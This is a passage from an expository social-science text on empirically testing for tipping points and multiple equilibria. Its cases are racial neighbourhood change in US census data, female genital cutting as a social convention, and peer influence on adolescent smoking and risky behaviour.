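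The researcher can then withdraw the treatment. A town that reached full recycling by treating 12 percent of its households would stay there, because full recycling is an equilibrium without any treatment. In a town with a single equilibrium at every treated share, recycling would fall back. Romero's laboratory groups kept some of the cooperation they had gained under temporarily better conditions, which is evidence of this kind. A convention that survives the departure of the people who introduced it is also such evidence, and an experimenter could test for this by removing the confederates from a naming game.

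In field experiments, a new behaviour may persist simply because the treatment has lasting effects on the people who received it, and researchers must rule this out. A family keeps the latrine it bought with a subsidy, and a mother who has learned how to treat diarrhoea does not forget when the visits stop. To test for this, researchers can compare the villages that jumped with those that did not. If treated people in the villages that did not jump also keep the new behaviour after the programme ends, the persistence comes from the treatment itself. If they give it up, while people in the villages that jumped continue, including those who never received anything, then the behaviour of others sustains it.

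## Observational studies of tipping and peer influence

Researchers can rarely randomise who moves into a neighbourhood or who a teenager's friends are, so they study these questions with censuses and surveys, in which nobody has assigned the share of each group that is treated. Such data might reveal multiple equilibria if similar groups cluster at very different levels of behaviour, or if behaviour changes abruptly once a group passes some point.

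Both patterns also have other explanations. People in one group share circumstances, so pupils at one school may smoke more because a nearby shop sells cigarettes to children. People also choose friends who resemble them. Suppose 20 percent of pupils smoke and nobody influences anybody. If pupils chose best friends at random, about 20 percent of smokers would have a best friend who smokes. If half of the smokers deliberately chose another smoker and the rest chose at random, the figure would be about 60 percent.

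Even when people influence one another, there may be only one equilibrium at a time, which moves steeply but continuously as conditions change. This is hard to distinguish from a jump using a census taken every ten years, so a study can establish peer influence without establishing a fold.

### Racial tipping in American neighbourhoods

Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), built a statistical test of Schelling's account of segregation. In their model, white and minority households bid for the same houses, and white households bid less once the minority share of the neighbourhood passes some level. A mixed neighbourhood can then be at a stable equilibrium. As minority households' demand for homes grows, the minority share rises gradually to a fold, beyond which only an all-minority neighbourhood is possible. Card and colleagues call the minority share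 at the fold the tipping point.

Growing demand has the same role here as a rising treated share in the recycling town. The census records how neighbourhoods change, but not demand. Neighbourhoods below the tipping point should change slowly, and those above it should lose white residents quickly.

Card and colleagues used data on up to 40,000 census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority residents. For each decade from 1970 to 2000, they calculated the change in a tract's white population as a percentage of its total population at the start of the decade.

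They located each city's tipping point in two ways. One was to try a step at every minority share up to 50 percent and keep the one that explained the most variation between tracts. The other was to draw a smooth curve through the data and find the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. The average tipping point was between 9 and 14 percent minority, depending on the method and the decade.

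A search like this will find a break even where none exists, because it picks the place where chance differences between tracts are largest. Card and colleagues therefore used a random two thirds of each city's tracts to locate the tipping point and the remaining third to measure the jump there. They pooled the cities, ordered the tracts by distance from their own city's tipping point, and fitted a smooth curve that allowed a break at that point.

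White population growth was lower in tracts just beyond the tipping point than in those just below it, by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. In Chicago in the 1970s, tracts with a minority share below 5.7 percent gained white residents on average, and those just above it lost many. In elementary schools, white enrolment growth was 7 points lower just beyond the tipping point in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher where white residents expressed more tolerant views in surveys. The estimates imply that the tipping points of San Diego and Memphis would differ by about 7.5 points, other things being equal.

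Controls for income, unemployment and housing hardly changed the results for the 1970s and 1980s, and reduced the 1990s drop from 7.3 points to no less than 5.5. These factors therefore cannot explain most of the break, though an unmeasured factor that changes abruptly at the same minority share could. Card and colleagues do not claim to rule out a steep but continuous response, and they count one near the tipping point as evidence of tipping, because a true jump would look like a slope if neighbourhoods within a city had somewhat different tipping points. This is reasonable, but it means the test cannot show that an equilibrium disappeared.

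In the model, minority households replace the white households that leave, but in the data minority population growth changed by at most 3 points at the tipping point, while total population growth fell by 10, 15 and 4 points in the three decades. Much of the break therefore came from slower total growth beyond the tipping point. The data fit the model better in the most built-up quarter of tracts, where developers had little room for new houses. In the 1990s, white growth there was 4.7 points lower beyond the tipping point and minority growth 4.7 points higher.

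### Easterly's test of the whole curve

Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census data and found little sign of tipping. In Schelling's model, the change in a neighbourhood's white share is the gap between the response curve and the diagonal. An unstable equilibrium would therefore appear as a white share above which neighbourhoods become whiter and below which they become less white. Easterly estimated this gap as a smooth function of the 1970 white share for about 41,000 tracts.

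| White share in 1970 | Predicted change in white share by 2000, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | −16 |
| 95% | −23 |
| 85% | −28 |
| 70% | −23 |
| 50% | −13 |
| 30% | −9 |

The white share was falling in mostly white neighbourhoods, whereas above a tipping point it should rise or stay the same. When Easterly let the height of the curve differ between 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City in Tennessee had a tipping point. After allowing for income and population density, he found one only for rich, sparsely populated tracts, of which there were six. Density was by far the strongest predictor of change, which suggests that many white residents were simply moving from cities to outer suburbs.

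Easterly's test has two weaknesses as evidence against a fold. First, it checks whether neighbourhoods with minority shares below the tipping point become whiter, but in the model of Card and colleagues those neighbourhoods can stay mixed. In a follow-up paper, *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?* (2008), Card, Mas and Rothstein found that tipping goes in one direction only, and that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attract both white and minority residents. Second, Easterly's main estimates fit the same shape of curve to every city. If tipping points vary between cities from 5 to 20 percent minority, the breaks will merge into a smooth dip. The table has such a dip, since tracts that were 85 percent white lost more than all-white ones.

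The curve also cannot describe a lasting process. If neighbourhoods kept following it, they would all eventually have a white share below 10 percent, but white people made up 72 percent of the population in Easterly's data in 2000.

Easterly objects to the test for a local break in white population growth because such a break is necessary for Schelling's story but not sufficient. Suppose a third of white households want a neighbourhood that is at least 30 percent white, a third want at least 60 percent and a third want at least 90 percent. The neighbourhood then has three tipping points, but if it slips below 90 percent white, it settles at two thirds white, not at zero. A break in growth is therefore not enough to predict how far the white share will fall.

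### Suburban growth and the tipping estimates

Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, repeated the analysis of Card and colleagues for different parts of the metropolitan areas. They classified tracts with fewer than 1,000 people per square kilometre as suburban and the rest as urban. They then divided the urban tracts by whether they lay within two tracts of the edge of a minority cluster, a group of adjoining tracts in which minority residents outnumber white ones. The table shows the estimated break in white population growth at the tipping point, in percentage points.

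| Decade | All tracts | Urban, near a minority cluster | Urban, further away | Suburban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |

In the 1970s and 1980s the largest breaks were in the suburbs, where few white residents were leaving. In the 1970s the white share fell by 25 percentage points or more in only 4 percent of suburban tracts, compared with 25 percent of urban tracts near a minority cluster. Suburbs on both sides of the tipping point were gaining white residents, but the whitest suburbs gained many more. White newcomers were avoiding places with more minority residents, which Davis and colleagues call "biased white suburbanization". The suburban break is evidence that white households' choices depended on who lived in a place, or on something correlated with it, but it does not show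 that mixed neighbourhoods lost their white residents.

In Chicago, the average changes in white population that Card and colleagues plotted below the tipping point were all positive, but individual tracts varied widely. Some lost nearly all their white residents, while others gained white newcomers equal to three times their initial population. The fast-growing tracts tended to be sparsely populated suburbs.

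The evidence for tipping is strongest in urban tracts near minority clusters. In the 1970s, white growth in these tracts was about 7 points lower beyond the tipping point, and minority growth was about 8 points higher. But a 7-point break over a decade is small compared with the changes many of these tracts went through. Davis and colleagues think that households also respond to the racial make-up of adjoining tracts, so change spreads outwards from the edges of clusters, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is not causal.

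The estimated size of the break also depends on the statistical method. Card and colleagues fitted one curve to tracts across a wide range of minority shares, which can make a sharp bend look like a jump. When Davis and colleagues used the now standard alternative, which fits straight lines to tracts close to the tipping point, the breaks were no longer distinguishable from zero. In a 2024 draft, they also left out tracts that had grown by more than 60 percent and obtained precise estimates of zero. That step is questionable because it selects tracts by their outcome. If white newcomers move in large numbers to tracts just below the tipping point, leaving out the fastest-growing tracts removes part of the difference under study. The 2025 version keeps the original method for its main comparisons and relies on the split by location.

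### Tipping points that move

Assuming a single tipping point for each city may also be too simple. *Threshold Regression with Nonparametric Sample Splitting* (2019) re-estimates tipping points from the same data and finds that they vary with a tract's unemployment rate, in different ways in different cities. Blair's *Beyond Racial Attitudes* (2023) infers tipping points for 38,000 tracts from households' choices between 1970 and 2010. At first, the average tipping point in a metropolitan area was associated mainly with residents' racial attitudes, but later it was more closely associated with the housing options available elsewhere in the area. An estimate from one decade may therefore not apply to the next, even in the same city.

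House prices may add to the effect of preferences. *Price and Prejudice* (Dorn, 2026) extended the analysis to 2010 and found that the number of white homeowners fell much more than the number of white renters after a neighbourhood tipped. Neighbourhoods with more homeowners also changed faster and had larger falls in house prices. Owners who expect their neighbours to sell have a financial reason to sell first, whatever they think of the newcomers. Card and colleagues, however, had found only modest changes in prices at the tipping point.

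Law and discrimination affect whole neighbourhoods, but census data capture them poorly. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, notes that some American housing ordinances limited minority entry into white neighbourhoods to keep those neighbourhoods below the supposed tipping threshold. Where such rules applied, neighbourhoods could remain very different in racial make-up even if white residents did not respond to one another.

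*Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2023) compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with homeowners who got one slightly further away on the same block. Both groups had much the same schools, prices and crime, so a difference in moving rates should reflect how close the new neighbour lived. Black and white homeowners were both more likely to move when the newcomer lived next door. This is good evidence of influence, but the study measured responses to a single household and does not show whether such responses add up to a jump.

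### Female genital cutting as a convention

In some societies, parents have their daughters' genitals cut, often in the belief that an uncut girl will not find a husband. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that the practice is a convention. Where every family cuts, a family that stops alone damages its daughter's marriage prospects, so the practice can persist even if most families would prefer to stop together. Mackie compared it with footbinding in China, which lasted for centuries and then ended within about a generation. Reformers had formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

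If families are much alike, this theory predicts that nearly all of them practise female genital cutting in some communities and hardly any do in others. It also predicts that once a large enough group has publicly given up cutting, the rest will follow. Aid organisations have used this idea to justify collective public declarations against the practice.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested whether cutting rates in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira bunched near 0 and 100 percent, as they would if cutting were a coordination norm. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the researchers looked for traces of henna on girls starting school, because families there apply it when a girl is cut. The rates varied widely without a clear gap, and families that cut lived alongside families that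 did not.

The main reply is that differences between families can hide a threshold. Suppose that in one kind of village 20 percent of families always cut, 40 percent never do, and the other 40 percent cut if more than half of the village does. The cutting rate can settle at 20 or 60 percent. In another kind of village, 40 percent always cut, 20 percent never do, and the rest conform in the same way, so the rate can settle at 40 or 80 percent. A survey of many villages of both kinds would find rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Further variation in the mix of families and in their thresholds would fill the gaps, even though every village could still jump by 40 percentage points.

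Villages may also be the wrong unit, because Mackie's argument concerns families who marry into one another. Suppose a village contains two groups that do not intermarry, and everyone in one group cuts while no one in the other does. The village's rate of cutting will equal the first group's share of the population, even though each group fits the theory.

The Sudanese data therefore count strongly against a convention among families with similar thresholds, but they do not rule out multiple equilibria. However, a theory that lets thresholds vary can fit almost any distribution of rates in a single survey, so testing it would require following communities as conditions change and looking for sudden falls in those rates. Shared circumstances matter less here than in the dispute about neighbourhoods, because the Sudanese rates do not cluster near the extremes.

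The reply also weakens the case for relying on a tipping point. In the first kind of village, a successful campaign would reduce cutting from 60 to 20 percent without changing what the most committed families do. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, modelled such campaigns and found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit how far a change spreads, even if everyone tends to conform.

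### Smoking in American schools

The model in the smoking study by Bisin and colleagues has several equilibria in 40 of 41 simulated schools, and the study did not assume a rule for selecting which one occurs. The direct way to fit such a model is to compute every equilibrium for each trial set of parameters and keep the combination of parameters and equilibria that fits the data best, which takes a great deal of computing. Assuming a rule, such as "the highest equilibrium always occurs", does not avoid this computing and may be wrong.

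Bisin and colleagues instead estimated the model in two steps. They first estimated each school's smoking rate from the survey. They then took that rate as given and estimated how a pupil's chance of smoking depended on the pupil's own characteristics, friends' smoking and the school's rate. Pupils in a school where 60 percent smoke respond to that rate, whatever the reason the school did not settle at 20 percent, so the observed rate already reflects which equilibrium was selected. In simulations, the two-step method was less precise than the full method but several orders of magnitude faster.

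The researcher computes the equilibria only after estimating the parameters, by solving the model at those estimates. Bisin and colleagues used this step to estimate that selection adds about 15 percent to smoking. They also simulated schools in which pupils did not care what others did. Actual smoking was about 70 percent lower than in that simulation, so peer influence appeared to reduce smoking. One explanation is that most pupils do not smoke, so conformity mostly discourages it.

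The 70 percent figure depends on what "no influence" means. The logit model of Brock and Durlauf, which Bisin and colleagues extended, codes the two choices as −1 and +1, so peers have no net effect when they are evenly split. With choices coded as 0 and 1, peers have no effect when none of them smokes. In a school where 20 percent smoke and γ, the strength of influence on the 0-to-1 scale, is 5, removing influence raises smoking to 53 percent under the first coding and lowers it to 8 percent under the second. Both versions fit the data equally well.

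The main objection to the study is that it sets aside both shared circumstances and people's tendency to choose similar friends. Either can inflate the estimated peer influence and therefore the estimated number of equilibria. Suppose 10 percent of pupils smoke in one large school and 30 percent in another. If pupils in the two schools have the same tastes, the difference in log odds implies that γ is 6.7, and the logit model has a single equilibrium whenever γ is below 4. If a shop that sells cigarettes to children near the second school accounts for half of the difference in log odds, γ is 3.4 and neither school can have more than one equilibrium.

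The model allows a steep response with a single equilibrium, but the estimates favour several equilibria. This conclusion depends on the assumed logistic shape and the estimated strength of influence.

### Pairs of best friends

Card and Giuliano (2013), in *Peer Effects and Multiple Equilibria in the Risky Behavior of Friends*, dealt more directly with friends' similarity. They used repeated interviews from the same national survey of adolescents to study pairs of best friends who had little experience of risky behaviour at the first interview. If one friend started having sex within the following year, the other was almost 5 percentage points more likely to do so, against a base of 11 percent. They found similar effects for smoking, marijuana use and truancy, and larger effects for girls.

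Starting with inexperienced pairs makes it unlikely that the two became friends because they already behaved alike. Friends may still share an inclination that shows only later, or a social circle that changes both of them, so Card and Giuliano included unobserved characteristics that friends may share. Their study separates influence from other explanations better than that of Bisin and colleagues, but it cannot rule out those explanations completely, because friends were not randomly assigned and the division between shared characteristics and influence depends partly on the assumed form of the model.

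The estimate also suggests that few pairs had two equilibria. An effect of 5 points means that about one pupil in 20 would start if the friend did but not otherwise. A pair has two equilibria only if this is true of both friends. If the two friends' thresholds were unrelated, one pair in 400 would have two equilibria. Friends resemble each other, so the true share is probably higher, but it cannot exceed one in 20.

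Influence of this size between best friends is also too weak to produce a jump across a whole school on its own. If each pupil who starts prompts an average of 0.05 others to start, the social multiplier is about 1.05. A jump would need influence from many more schoolmates, as in the model of Bisin and colleagues, and this wider influence is the hardest to separate from the effects of shared circumstances.
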